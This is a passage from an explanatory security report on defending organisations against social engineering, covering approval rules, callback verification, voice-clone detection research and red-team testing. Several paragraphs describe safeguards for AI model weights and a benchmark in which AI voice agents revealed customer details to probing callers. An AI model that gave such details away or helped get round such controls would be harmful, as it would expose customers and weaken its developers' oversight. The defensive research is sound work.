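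Approvers should have different jobs and different information. Two engineers on the same team are likely to believe the same story about a database move. The head of customer service would know whether anyone had planned for the move, and someone in purchasing could look up the contract with the new supplier. One of them should also confirm the request through a separate channel with the engineer who made it.

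The group of eligible people should be small, though an attacker can more easily work out whom to befriend in a small group. The system can make such targeting harder by choosing at random which members receive each request. If any two of five people can approve a request, the chance that two of them independently approve it by mistake is 2.3%. If the system picks two of the five and only those two can approve, the chance falls to 0.25%. The company has to limit repeat requests, or an attacker could resubmit until the system picked the people they had befriended.

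### Approving out of habit

All these calculations assume that approvers read what they approve. If habit raised each person's chance of approving a false request from 5% to 30%, the chance of getting three approvals out of five would rise from 0.12% to 16%.

An approver who sees ten requests a day handles more than 2,000 a year. If one of them is malicious, someone who approves everything will be right more than 99.9% of the time and will rarely get any sign that this is a bad policy. Rivas and colleagues advise designers to assume that approvers are highly likely to sign without reading.

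Laboratory research has found similar results. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to checking luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance and colleagues, 2018) found that people paid less attention to security warnings over a working week, and that changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. Neither experiment involved approving a colleague's request, so the size of the effect in a company is uncertain.

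The most promising remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. If the example company requires approval for every password reset, its approvers will soon stop reading the requests. It could instead require approval only for a few actions that could cause harm, and let software allow or refuse the rest under fixed rules.

Approvers should not see one another's decisions before making their own. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being deceived when deciding alone, but a 40% chance of approving a fraudulent request after seeing that a colleague has approved it. The chance of getting two approvals is then 2%, eight times the 0.25% expected if they decided independently. Refusing should also be easy. A junior employee may hesitate to question a director's request, so the system could let her pass it to the security team without giving a reason.

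### Approval rules outside finance

Google has used multi-party authorization internally for years. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), by Adkins, Beyer and other Google engineers, describes it as protecting against both mistakes and malicious insiders. The book notes that approvers in a large company often use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to take over several. For sensitive operations, it suggests also requiring approval from a separate, more secure device, such as a locked-down phone. The separate device would also help against a false display like the one at Bybit.

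Smaller companies can buy similar controls. Google Workspace can require a second senior administrator to approve changes to sensitive settings, such as those for two-step sign-in. Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, can hold certain changes, including new scripts for company computers, until another administrator approves them. The second approval is important because one command in such a service can reach every laptop in the company. Before relying on either product's control, a buyer should test whether one administrator acting alone can switch it off, add an approver or make the same change through another tool.

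AI developers use two-person rules to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, lists two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes multi-party approval among the access controls for the weights of unreleased models.

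*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending AI systems against the most capable attackers, would require at least one approver for any operation on the weights to be a designated custodian. Software or split keys must enforce the rule. The stated reason is that private companies have limited means of vetting their staff, which applies to both persuasion and bribery. The standard also repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating approvers to make collusion harder, and to consider the risks of waiting for a second person in an emergency.

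A commitment to two-person approval may not cover every insider. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes an earlier Anthropic policy whose ASL-3 standard did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had or could request access to systems that process weights. A persuasive attacker would most want to reach these people. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reports that the company's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry extend this to chief executives.

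Approval rules for people also don't cover the software that reads the weights whenever a customer uses the model. An attacker who persuaded an engineer to alter that software might not need to request access at all, much as the Binance thieves got their signatures from an automated service. Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were 20 gigabytes a day, copying them out would take 100 days, even if the attacker had deceived every approver.

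## Confirming a request through a second channel

Out-of-band confirmation means checking a request through a separate channel from the one it arrived on. An approver who replies to the original message to ask whether the engineer really requested the database move may be asking an attacker. Using a second channel is an old defence against impersonation and takes little effort, but people often choose one that is not really separate.

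### What makes a channel separate

A channel is separate if the company recorded its address before the request arrived, the person checking the request makes the contact, and the attacker does not control the channel. The address can be a phone number, an app on a registered phone, or a colleague's desk.

Replying to a message meets none of these conditions. The reply goes to an address that came with the message, it continues a conversation the attacker started, and the attacker reads it. A genuine address is no safer if the attacker has taken over the account behind it. PYMNTS's *Hackers Spoof IT Helpdesk Numbers to Steal Enterprise Cloud Data* reports that UNC6671, the voice-phishing group, deleted company-wide security alerts from the mailboxes it controlled.

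Caller ID fails too, because a caller can falsify the number it shows. According to PYMNTS, Google found in August 2026 that some of the group's calls seemed to come from the help desk's real number. An employee who checked that number against the staff directory would have found a match, even though she was talking to an attacker. To be sure of reaching the real help desk, she would have had to hang up and dial the number in the directory.

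Recognizing a caller's voice does not confirm a request through a second channel. In an attack, the voice comes over a call the attacker placed, and anyone with a short recording may be able to copy it.

A single attacker can also control both channels. Someone who has taken over a phone number receives both the texts and the calls to it. If an employee uses the same account to read her email and edit her staff directory entry, an attacker who controls that account can read her email and change the number colleagues would call to confirm a request.

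### Recognising a cloned voice

Recent experiments suggest that recognising a voice offers little protection against AI clones. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Listeners said yes 69% of the time when both recordings were real and came from one person, 59% when one was an AI clone, and 26% when the recordings were real but came from two different people.

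Suppose a help-desk agent believes that 10% of callers with a certain kind of urgent request are impostors using a cloned voice. If the voice sounds right, the chance that this caller is an impostor falls only to 8.7%:

0.1 × 0.59 / (0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9 × 0.69)

The listeners correctly named the speaker, always a public figure, in only about a fifth of trials. A close colleague might do better.

The clones were more convincing in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). Participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. Each speaker's clips came from the same recording set-up, which probably made them easier to match than the interviews and podcasts Tang and Groh used.

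People do little better when asked whether a voice is artificial. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, a difference that chance could explain. *Can You Tell It's AI?* reports that 22 people got only 37.5% of scam-call clips right, which is worse than guessing, but the study is too small to prove much.

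The largest of these experiments, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected judgements from 1,768 people on 138 voice generators. Listeners spotted 71% of fakes, about the same as in 2021, but only 61% of those from commercial systems. Their accuracy on real speech fell from 73% to 64%. People have apparently become more suspicious of voices in general without getting better at spotting fakes.

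Software did better in that experiment. It was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only about 84% of the time on two kinds of generator. If it wrongly flagged 5.5% of genuine calls, a help desk that took 200 genuine calls a day would get 11 false alarms a day. Staff have good reason to check a caller the software flags, but little reason to trust a caller just because it raised no alarm.

### The video call at Arup

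Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. A Hong Kong police officer quoted by Fortune (2024) said that everyone the employee saw was fake. The fraudsters had reportedly built the likenesses from recordings of past online meetings.

The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) and learned of the fraud only after checking with the company (Fortune, 2024). "None of our systems were compromised," Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025). Greig later used open-source software to make a live fake video of himself in about 45 minutes, though it was not very convincing.

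A call that an attacker set up is a single channel under the attacker's control, even if several familiar faces appear on it and seem like separate witnesses. The check that exposed the fraud would have prevented it if the employee had made it before the first transfer, and might have stopped the other fourteen transfers if made after the first.

### Who should make the check

A rule that tells employees to confirm unusual requests works only if the person the attacker is talking to follows it. If that person believes the attacker's story, they may see no need to check, or the story may include a reason not to.

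US prosecutors describe a group that planned for this. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment on 5 November. ("Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's name for AI.) Prosecutors allege that the three defendants used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and took about $129 million from companies. The defendants are awaiting extradition from Europe, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). No court has convicted them on these charges, which lawyers for one of them deny.

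*A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes an alleged scheme in which a false chief executive told an employee about a confidential deal and a false lawyer then supplied the bank details. Heaton argues that the false lawyer was there to stop anyone from checking. A British technology company reportedly lost about $11.5 million, and a Missouri hospital system nearly $5 million.

Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes a handwritten script included in the indictment. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. The employee would then feel that consulting a colleague meant going behind the boss's back.

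The group allegedly also tried to get about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank. The impersonation convinced an employee, who authorised the payment, but the bank's back office stopped it. The case is better evidence for giving someone other than the authorising employee the power to hold a payment than for any particular way of confirming one.

At the example company, the payment system should therefore hold any unusual request until someone who has not spoken to the caller records that they have verified it. The employee who took the call should not be able to release the payment or mark the request as verified.

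### Calling back on a recorded number

*Deepfake Voice Calls* (Sreedharan, 2026) advises hanging up and calling the requester on a number already in the company's directory, never one the caller supplies. If a supplier seems to have changed its bank account and a colleague makes the check, the procedure has four steps.

1. The clerk enters the new account, and the system blocks payments to it.
2. A colleague finds the supplier's number in the signed contract and calls it from her own phone.
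3. She asks whether the supplier has changed banks and, if so, asks for the new account details. She does not read them out, because a busy person might just agree.
4. She enters the details she hears, and the system unblocks the account only if they match.

An employee who confirms a requested change by phone can rely on the number she dialled as evidence of whom she reached, so she does not have to recognise anyone's voice. If the company gets 15 such requests a week and each call takes ten minutes, confirming them takes two and a half hours of work a week.

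| How a callback can fail | What limits the damage |
|---|---|
| The attacker persuades a mobile operator to move the number to another SIM card | Use a desk phone or the company's app for the most harmful requests |
| The attacker had the number on file changed weeks earlier | Confirm each change on the old number, and wait a month before relying on the new one |
| The attacker has set up call forwarding | Confirm large requests through a second recorded address as well |
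| Nobody answers, and the request is urgent | Name a deputy in advance, and treat no answer as a refusal |

The changed number deserves the most attention because an attacker can change it long before making the request that matters. Updating a phone number looks harmless, so a company may let any employee do it on a web page. If colleagues use that number to confirm requests, changing it should require the same care as registering a new key.

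### A prompt that shows the action

A company app can make the check without a phone call. Suppose someone asks to add a security key to an employee's account.

1. The server sends the request to the app on the phone that the company registered for her.
2. The app shows the exact action, such as "Add a new security key to your account", with the time and the computer the request came from.
3. If she agrees, she unlocks the phone, and the app signs a message containing the account, the new key's fingerprint, a request number and an expiry time.
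4. The server checks the signature and adds that key only.

She learns far more from this than from the sign-in prompts and codes that attackers relay, which confirm only that she is signing in somewhere. But a caller can prepare her for it by saying, "You'll see a message about a new key in a moment. That's the migration, so please accept it." When the message appears as he predicted, she finds him more believable and approves the request, even though the message accurately describes the attack.

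A better prompt could ask her to type the serial number printed on the new key, which she can't see unless she has the key. The caller can read her the number of his own key, so the server should also reject any key that the company did not issue to her. The app could warn her that the help desk never asks for approval during a call. A time lock of an hour, with an alert to the security team, would also help.

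The prompt is also useless if the attacker has already registered his own phone to her account, since the server will then send the prompt to him. If malware controls her phone, the screen may show her something other than what she is signing, as the false display did to Bybit's signers.

### How Europe ties a code to a payment

Transaction binding makes a confirmation valid only for the details the person agreed to. European payment law requires it for online payments under the name "dynamic linking". Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* has four requirements:

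- The payer must see the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to both.
- The bank may accept the code only for that amount and that payee.
- Any change to either one must make the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

The article leaves the method to the bank. For example, the customer's app and the bank can share a secret key *K*, and the app can compute

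code = MAC(*K*, payee ‖ amount ‖ *n*)

where *n* is a number the bank uses only once, and MAC is a message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can predict without *K*. The bank repeats the calculation with the details of the payment it is about to make, and refuses the payment if the two codes differ.

Suppose a clerk is paying €18,400 to a paper supplier.

| What the attacker does | What the clerk's app shows | Result |
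|---|---|---|
| Changes the payee's account after she confirms | The supplier's account | The codes differ, and the bank refuses the payment |
| Changes the payee's account before she confirms | The attacker's account | She can refuse, if she notices |
| Convinces her that the supplier has changed banks | The account she expects | The codes match, and the attacker gets the money |

When a customer confirms several payments together, the article requires the code to cover the total and the list of payees, but not the amount each payee receives. A company that writes its own rule should close this small gap by making the code cover each amount as well.

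The same idea works for access, so the app's signature in the key example covers the new key's fingerprint. The prompt should rely on facts the server can establish, such as the key's model and whether the company issued it. An attacker can choose a reassuring label, as the notices of new passkeys showed.

### Agreed phrases

A phrase that two people agreed on in person is useful when the company's systems are down because it needs no technology. The person who receives a strange request asks the caller for the phrase and refuses if the caller does not know it. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a voice researcher's advice that every family have one. For companies, Sreedharan suggests a phrase for payments above a set amount and warns against creating or confirming it during the same call as the payment request.

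However, a phrase is a secret, so an attacker can persuade someone to reveal it. The attacker could phone the finance director, imitating the chief executive, and ask the director to say the phrase first as proof of identity. Anyone who overhears the phrase or finds a recording of the call can use it too.

If forty administrators shared one secret phrase, an attacker would need only one of them to reveal it. Giving each pair its own phrase would require 780 phrases (40 × 39 / 2). Phrases therefore suit a handful of people, who can keep a short list on paper and cross off each one after use. Even then, a correct phrase should only allow the conversation to continue, not release a payment or add a key.

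### Proof for staff and for the help desk

Employees and the help desk each need to know that a caller claiming to be from the other is genuine. Nelson (2026) calls for this "bi-directional" security in *Why your help desk is still your biggest security risk*.

In the simplest version, the help desk never phones people to ask them to do something. If a help-desk agent needs to speak to an employee, he puts a message in her support ticket. She opens the company's app, signs in with her key and starts the call from there. The agent's screen shows who she is, and her app shows which agent has answered and which ticket he is working on. She doesn't have to identify herself by reading out information that an earlier caller could have obtained from her. An employee who has lost every key can't use this method and has to recover her account in person.

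Some designs instead show both people the same number and have one read it to the other. An attacker can defeat this with a relay attack, making two calls at once and posing as the employee to the help desk and as the help desk to the employee. When the help desk agent reads out the number, the attacker repeats it to the employee, who sees that it matches.

Showing the purpose of the call on both screens helps. If the employee's app displays "You have asked to replace a lost key" while the caller is talking about a mail migration, she has a reason to hang up. But a caller who has won her trust can explain the difference away, so the help desk should still be unable to add the key during the call.

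### Payments that the real customer approves

When confirmation works, attackers turn to the person confirming, as European fraud figures show. In the European Economic Area, payment orders that a fraudster had altered made up only 1% to 2% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in every half-year from 2022 to 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Dynamic linking is meant to prevent such changes, though the figures cannot show how common they would be without it.

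The value of fraudulent transfers grew by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion. Payments that fraudsters had tricked the payer into making rose from about €1.3 billion (65% of the total) to €1.85 billion (74%), while all other kinds together fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. Customers bore around 85% of the losses from transfer fraud.

EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but that countering the manipulation of payers will require new measures. One of these, Verification of Payee, became mandatory for most euro-area payment providers in October 2025. It compares the name the payer enters with the name on the account and warns the payer if they don't match. This exposes a fraudulent account held under a different name, unless the fraudster has told the payer to expect the warning.

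Confirmation can prove who is asking and for what, but not that the person hasn't been deceived. If Arup's bank had sent the employee a prompt that accurately showed the amount and account, he would presumably have approved it. The Russia expert Keir Giles would likewise have confirmed every app-specific password, because he had created them himself.

A good check therefore traces the request back to someone who knows the underlying fact directly, such as a supplier who knows its own bank account. Asking the real chief financial officer would have ended the Arup fraud, because he knew whether he had ordered the transfers. In a fraud where a fake lawyer has convinced the chief financial officer too, someone has to call the real law firm or the other party to the deal.

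Some requests have no separate requester to call. An administrator who believes that her employer is hiding a crime, and who wants to send its files to a supposed journalist, is making the request herself. A callback would reach her, and a confirmation prompt would describe the files correctly, so she would approve the request either way.

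## Testing the design with simulated attacks

Once the example company has made these changes, it can test them by asking one of its forty administrators to spend a morning on the phone with a tester and do everything he says. He tries to add his own key to her account, connect an outside app to her mail and have her approve a new role. He doesn't have to persuade her of anything, so a method that fails for him would also fail for the most persuasive caller.

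Unlike the cooperative test, calls to staff who don't know they're being tested measure how often people comply and how quickly somebody raises the alarm. These calls take longer and can upset people, so it makes sense to first fix any problems found in the cooperative test.

### Permission and a written goal

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation with its permission. The permission should be in writing, name the systems and dates, and come from someone with the authority to give it. At least two people at the organisation should know about the test and be able to stop it.

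Staff should know that simulated attacks happen, but not when. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, where staff were assured that their results would not affect their employment. Without that promise, an employee who has just given something to a caller has a reason not to report it. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied a financial technology company and excluded distressing pretexts, such as a family emergency.

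The example company should also exclude bribes, threats and calls to personal phones from the test. Real attackers don't follow these limits, so the simulated attack will be milder than a real one.

Testers should use invented accounts and decoy files, so that a successful attack exposes nothing real. They also have to remove anything they added once the test ends. WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) got into one organisation through a web shell (a hidden program for controlling a server) left over from another firm's security test. A test key left on an administrator's account would be just as useful to an attacker.

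The test needs a specific goal, such as "Within five working days, starting from public information, register to the test administrator's account a key that the company did not issue, and sign in with it." A goal like "See whether the help desk is secure" is too vague for anyone to tell whether the test succeeded.

### A test for every route

The company can test each route in its original list, including the ones it believes it has closed.

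| Route | Test | Result the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with a password and code | A cooperating employee types everything she can into a false test page | The tester cannot sign in |
| Sign-in prompt on a phone | The tester enters her real password and tries every other method on offer | No prompt reaches her phone |
| Outside app | She tries to connect a harmless test app | The service refuses, or sends the request to the named approvers |
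| Replacement of a lost phone or key | The tester calls the help desk | The agent suspends the key and books an appointment |
| New administrator role | One administrator tries to grant it alone | The system requires other approvers |
| Break-glass account | One person tries to open it alone | The system requires a second person and sends an alert |
| Remote maintenance by a supplier | A supplier's engineer cooperates with the tester | The engineer can reach only the system under repair |
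| Transfer of a phone number | The company gives the tester a SIM card for an employee's number | The number alone opens nothing |
| Recovery of the master cloud account | The owner of a spare account starts a genuine recovery | The provider asks for proof that a caller could not supply |

The last three routes involve other companies, and the testers must not deceive those companies' staff without the companies' consent. The SIM card avoids this problem by simulating the result of successfully deceiving the mobile operator's staff.

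For the help-desk calls, the tester might say that he is abroad and has lost both keys, and correctly name his manager. If one agent refuses, he calls again to try another. In some calls he should ask only for information, such as which phone number the company has on file. A few calls should come from real employees with real problems, because a help desk that refused everybody would pass every simulated attack.

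To test key enrolment, the cooperating administrator tries every way of adding the tester's key to her account. She tries the registration page, a binding code, a temporary access code and a remote-control session, and then asks a colleague to add it for her. The tester should use the same model of key that the company issues, so that a check of the key's model alone will not stop him. He should also confirm that a legitimate key registers normally, because he might otherwise mistake a broken page for a working defence.

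To test the misleading approval, the tester files a request to raise the cap on customer records for one support agent, but attaches a command that would raise it for all 300. The command runs on a copy of the database, so an approval does no harm. Approvers who accept the request when their screen shows the command's true effect are probably not reading it. If the screen shows only the tester's description, they could not have noticed the mismatch.

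The longest test lasts a week or two and starts with one employee who is already persuaded. Red teams call this an "assumed breach" because the tester starts with access already granted. For example, a support agent copies all the decoy records she can, or an engineer runs a program that the tester sends him. The company measures how far the tester gets and how long it takes anyone to notice.

### What red teams have found

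CISA (2023) describes a red-team assessment of an organisation with mature defences. Requests for a second sign-in factor kept the team out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time on another. But the staff never detected the team, even when it tried to trigger a response.

CISA ran another test at a federal agency for eight months in 2023. According to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024), the red team entered through an unpatched server and later used phishing to gain full control of the domain, the system that manages the agency's accounts and computers. CISA then worked directly with the agency's defenders on the weaknesses it had found.

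In August 2026, CISA published the results of simultaneous tests at two organisations, one in government services and one in water. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that the teams took full control of both domains and got into both cloud environments. One organisation learned of this only when CISA told it. Its security team had received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

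The other organisation's defenders quarantined the first intrusion, so CISA switched to an assumed breach, according to GRC Report. This let CISA test the inner defences anyway. Cyber Security News' *CISA Red Team Breaches Critical Infrastructure* reports that both attacks began with phishing, but Breached.Company (2026) seems to trace them to an internet-exposed system. The tests are better evidence of what happens after an attacker gets in than of how easily staff can be deceived.

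The security company NCC Group has used AI voices against real clients. Its September 2025 publication, Alobera, López and Lasa's *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, describes software that changes a caller's voice into someone else's during a call. Training took a few hours on a laptop and a few minutes of public recordings. Consultants combined the cloned voice with a false caller ID and persuaded clients' staff to reset passwords and change email addresses.

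This shows the method can work, but Alobera and colleagues do not give the number of calls or the share that succeeded. A human specialist conducted every conversation, and there seems to be no published exercise in which an AI agent phoned an organisation's staff and ran the conversation itself.

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, reports a success rate for human callers from a controlled experiment. Four callers phoned 48 employees, told them their computers were sending spam and asked them to download and run a program. Of the employees who had not received a warning campaign, 46% did so. That is well above the 1% to 25% suggested earlier as a working range for one person, though the sample was tiny and the experiment is about ten years old.

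### What to record

For each attempt, the company should record whether the tester gained access, which control stopped him if he didn't, how long it took someone to report the attempt, and whether staff broke a rule or followed rules that allowed the attack. Here are four hypothetical results.

| Test | Access gained | What stopped it | First report | Staff and the rules | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
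| Caller wants a replacement key | No | Agents cannot add keys | After 6 minutes | Followed them | None |
| Caller asks which phone number is on file | No, but the agent read it out | Nothing | Never | Followed them, as no rule forbids it | Redesign |
| Caller wants that number changed | Yes | Nothing | After 2 days | Broke one by skipping the callback | Retrain, or make the system enforce the callback |
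| Misleading request to lift the record cap | Yes | Nothing | Never | Followed them, but the screen hid the true effect | Redesign |

Only the column on rules shows whether to retrain people or change the design. In the second and fourth rows, perfectly trained staff would have done the same thing, so the fault is in the rules. The procedure that Clorox says its help desk ignored had the same flaw. In the third row, retraining makes sense if one agent skipped the callback, but if half of them skip it, the rule is probably impractical.

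The second row shows why the company should record what the caller learned as well as what he could access. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested eleven AI voice agents that answer customers' calls. The agents passed all 33 calls in one scenario where the caller tried to bypass verification outright, but only 13 of 33 when the caller tried to find out which detail was wrong, and 11 of 33 when the caller probed for a name or address. An attacker could use those details to get through verification on the next call.

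Reporting times mean little unless the company compares them with how long an attack takes. In the study by Rozema and Davis, half of the employees who reported a simulated phishing email did so within 21 minutes. Of the 17 emails that employees both reported and clicked on, 9 were reported before anyone clicked. But a phone call has only one recipient, so no colleague can report it first. In one of the false passkey enrolments described earlier, the attackers added their own sign-in method in under three minutes.

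### How much retraining helps

Ho and colleagues randomly assigned 19,789 UC San Diego Health employees to five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Each of four groups saw a different kind of training page when they clicked, and the control group saw an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked roughly 12% of the time and the control group roughly 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

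The choice of email affected click rates far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a false notice about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Annual security training made no measurable difference, no matter how recently employees had taken it.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but this may be because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. The trial covered one organisation and measured clicks, not stolen passwords or reporting. The error page may also have taught the control group something.

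Rozema and Davis tested 12,511 employees and found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports. Trained staff clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained staff 9.8%. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, so the margin of error is almost three percentage points. The study therefore can't rule out a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health. An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), had concluded that interactive training increased reporting by 37%, but the later paper does not support this.

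Some evidence also favours training. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found a clear benefit overall. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by about one standard deviation. Its effect on behaviour was about a third as large, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.80) includes zero.

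Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much larger improvement among about 1,300 employees of 20 companies, who had to complete a lesson after every mistake. Unsafe responses fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% at the end of the year. But the study had no untrained group, and success rates for individual emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have caused some of the fall.

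Tóth and colleagues also found that about 70% of people who made one mistake did not make another, but chance alone could produce this result. If nobody learned and everyone had a 5.1% chance (the study's average) of falling for each of ten emails, 78% of those who made a mistake would make only one. Better evidence for training is that new employees, who were less than 10% of the workforce, accounted for about a quarter of the failures during hiring periods. But new employees also know less about what normal company email looks like.

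*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated phishing campaigns. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but a click also made the next one more likely. Training pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or that addressed emotions and mental shortcuts, largely prevented this effect. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly stronger.

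The example company could therefore keep its training short and spend most of it on how to report a suspicious call. People who repeatedly fail tests could be among the first to receive security keys, and should not have wide access in the meantime.

### Sixty calls without a success

Suppose testers call the help desk 60 times, five times for each agent, and never gain access. If the true chance of success on each call is *p*, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 calls would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

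| Test calls, all unsuccessful | Highest true rate still plausible | Attacker's chance of success in 20 calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% |

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would have to call each of the twelve agents about 250 times, and the agents would soon recognise them. An AI help-desk agent is easier to test in bulk because it can take thousands of calls on a separate copy of the system. But the test has to be large, because an AI agent that passed all 33 calls in a small test could still fail almost 9% of the time.

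The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent. If the testers used only five stories, and each story always works or always fails on this help desk, they have effectively run five tests. In that case, up to 45% of similar stories might work.

A scripted test also understates the danger from an attacker who learns. If nine of ten stories succeed 1% of the time and the tenth succeeds 41% of the time, testers who choose at random will measure an average rate of 5%. An attacker who has discovered the best story has a 65% chance of succeeding within two calls. Google Cloud describes how an attacker might also chain impersonations, for example by posing as a help-desk employee, recording the administrator who answers, and using the recording in a later call. Testers can imitate such an attacker more closely if the company lets them improvise and use what they learn from one call in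 the next.

The test with the cooperating administrator avoids these problems because she has already agreed to everything. For that route, one careful test is more informative than 3,000 calls, because if the system refuses the tester's key, it will refuse the same attempt from any administrator with the same settings, whatever a caller says and however often he tries.

A refused attempt proves only that one way in is closed. To show that the whole route is closed, the company has to check every person and program that can change its record of registered keys, and confirm that none of them can add a key the company did not issue. Software can repeat many of these checks every night, which matters because one changed setting can reopen the route, and the help desk's record of refused calls would not show the change.

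## Decisions that still depend on human judgement

Even when the example company's system refuses the tester's key, somebody can change the setting that makes it refuse. The company could require several approvals for that change, but the approvers would still have to decide when to agree. However many rules the company adds, someone can still change or waive the last one, and a persuasive attacker will try to find that person.

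### Why some discretion has to remain

A company needs people who can change its rules, because rules go out of date. If a manufacturer found a flaw in the company's security keys, someone would have to allow a different model that day. People can also lose every proof of identity at once, for example in a house fire.

Access rules can themselves cause an emergency, as Microsoft describes for Entra, its sign-in service. An organisation can keep every senior administrator role inactive until an approver activates it. If the organisation names no approvers, the job falls to senior administrators whose roles are already active. If there are none, nobody can approve a request and the organisation is locked out.

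A company can refuse every exception to its authentication rules, and for most requests this works. An employee who has lost both security keys can wait until she gets to an office, even if she loses a day or two of work. But some organisations can't wait that long.

Suppose a payment company earns £100,000 an hour in fees, and a faulty update stops all payments and locks out every administrator. The company can recover in two hours if it has an emergency account; otherwise it has to prove its identity to its cloud provider, which takes two days. The extra 46 hours cost it £4.6 million in fees, and the shops that rely on it lose far more. If this happens once every ten years, the emergency account saves the company an average of £460,000 a year.

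Suppose an attacker who got into that account would cause £50 million of damage. The account is worth keeping only if the chance of such a break-in is below 0.92% a year. If any of twelve people could access it alone, and each had a 1% chance of being deceived in a year, the chance would be 11%, which is far too high. If access took two named people, the chance would be 0.01%, plus the chance that an attacker fools both with the same story. The company should therefore keep the account but require two named people to access it.

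In a hospital, a lockout can injure people. Suppose 500 patients each receive ten doses of medicine a day, and a lockout forces nurses to work from paper. If this causes one extra error in every 100 doses, a two-day lockout would cause 100 extra errors. Letting a nurse open a patient's record without the usual permission, and checking afterwards whether she had a reason, would do much less harm. In any case, the health privacy law HIPAA requires American hospitals to have a procedure for emergency access.

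These figures are invented, but they suggest that refusing every exception makes sense only where waiting does little harm. At least five kinds of decision still depend on human judgement.

| Decision | Why software cannot settle it | What limits the harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire and trust | Good work and good references can be part of a deception | Little access at first, and no power to act alone |
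| Who someone is when they get their first key | There is no earlier key to check against | Handing over the key in person |
| When to use a break-glass account | Nobody can list every emergency in advance | Two people, a written request and an alert |
| Whether an authenticated request is wise | The system can check who is asking, but not whether someone has misled them | A delay, and a second person who can cancel |
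| Whether to relax a control | The control cannot show whether it is still needed | An end date |

### Hiring someone under a false name

In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American security training company, discovered that a software engineer it had just hired was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes four video interviews, a reference check and a background check. The background check came back clear because the identity belonged to a real person. The laptop KnowBe4 sent him began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Security staff contacted him that evening and cut off the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alerts. He took no data, partly because new staff start with no access to production systems.

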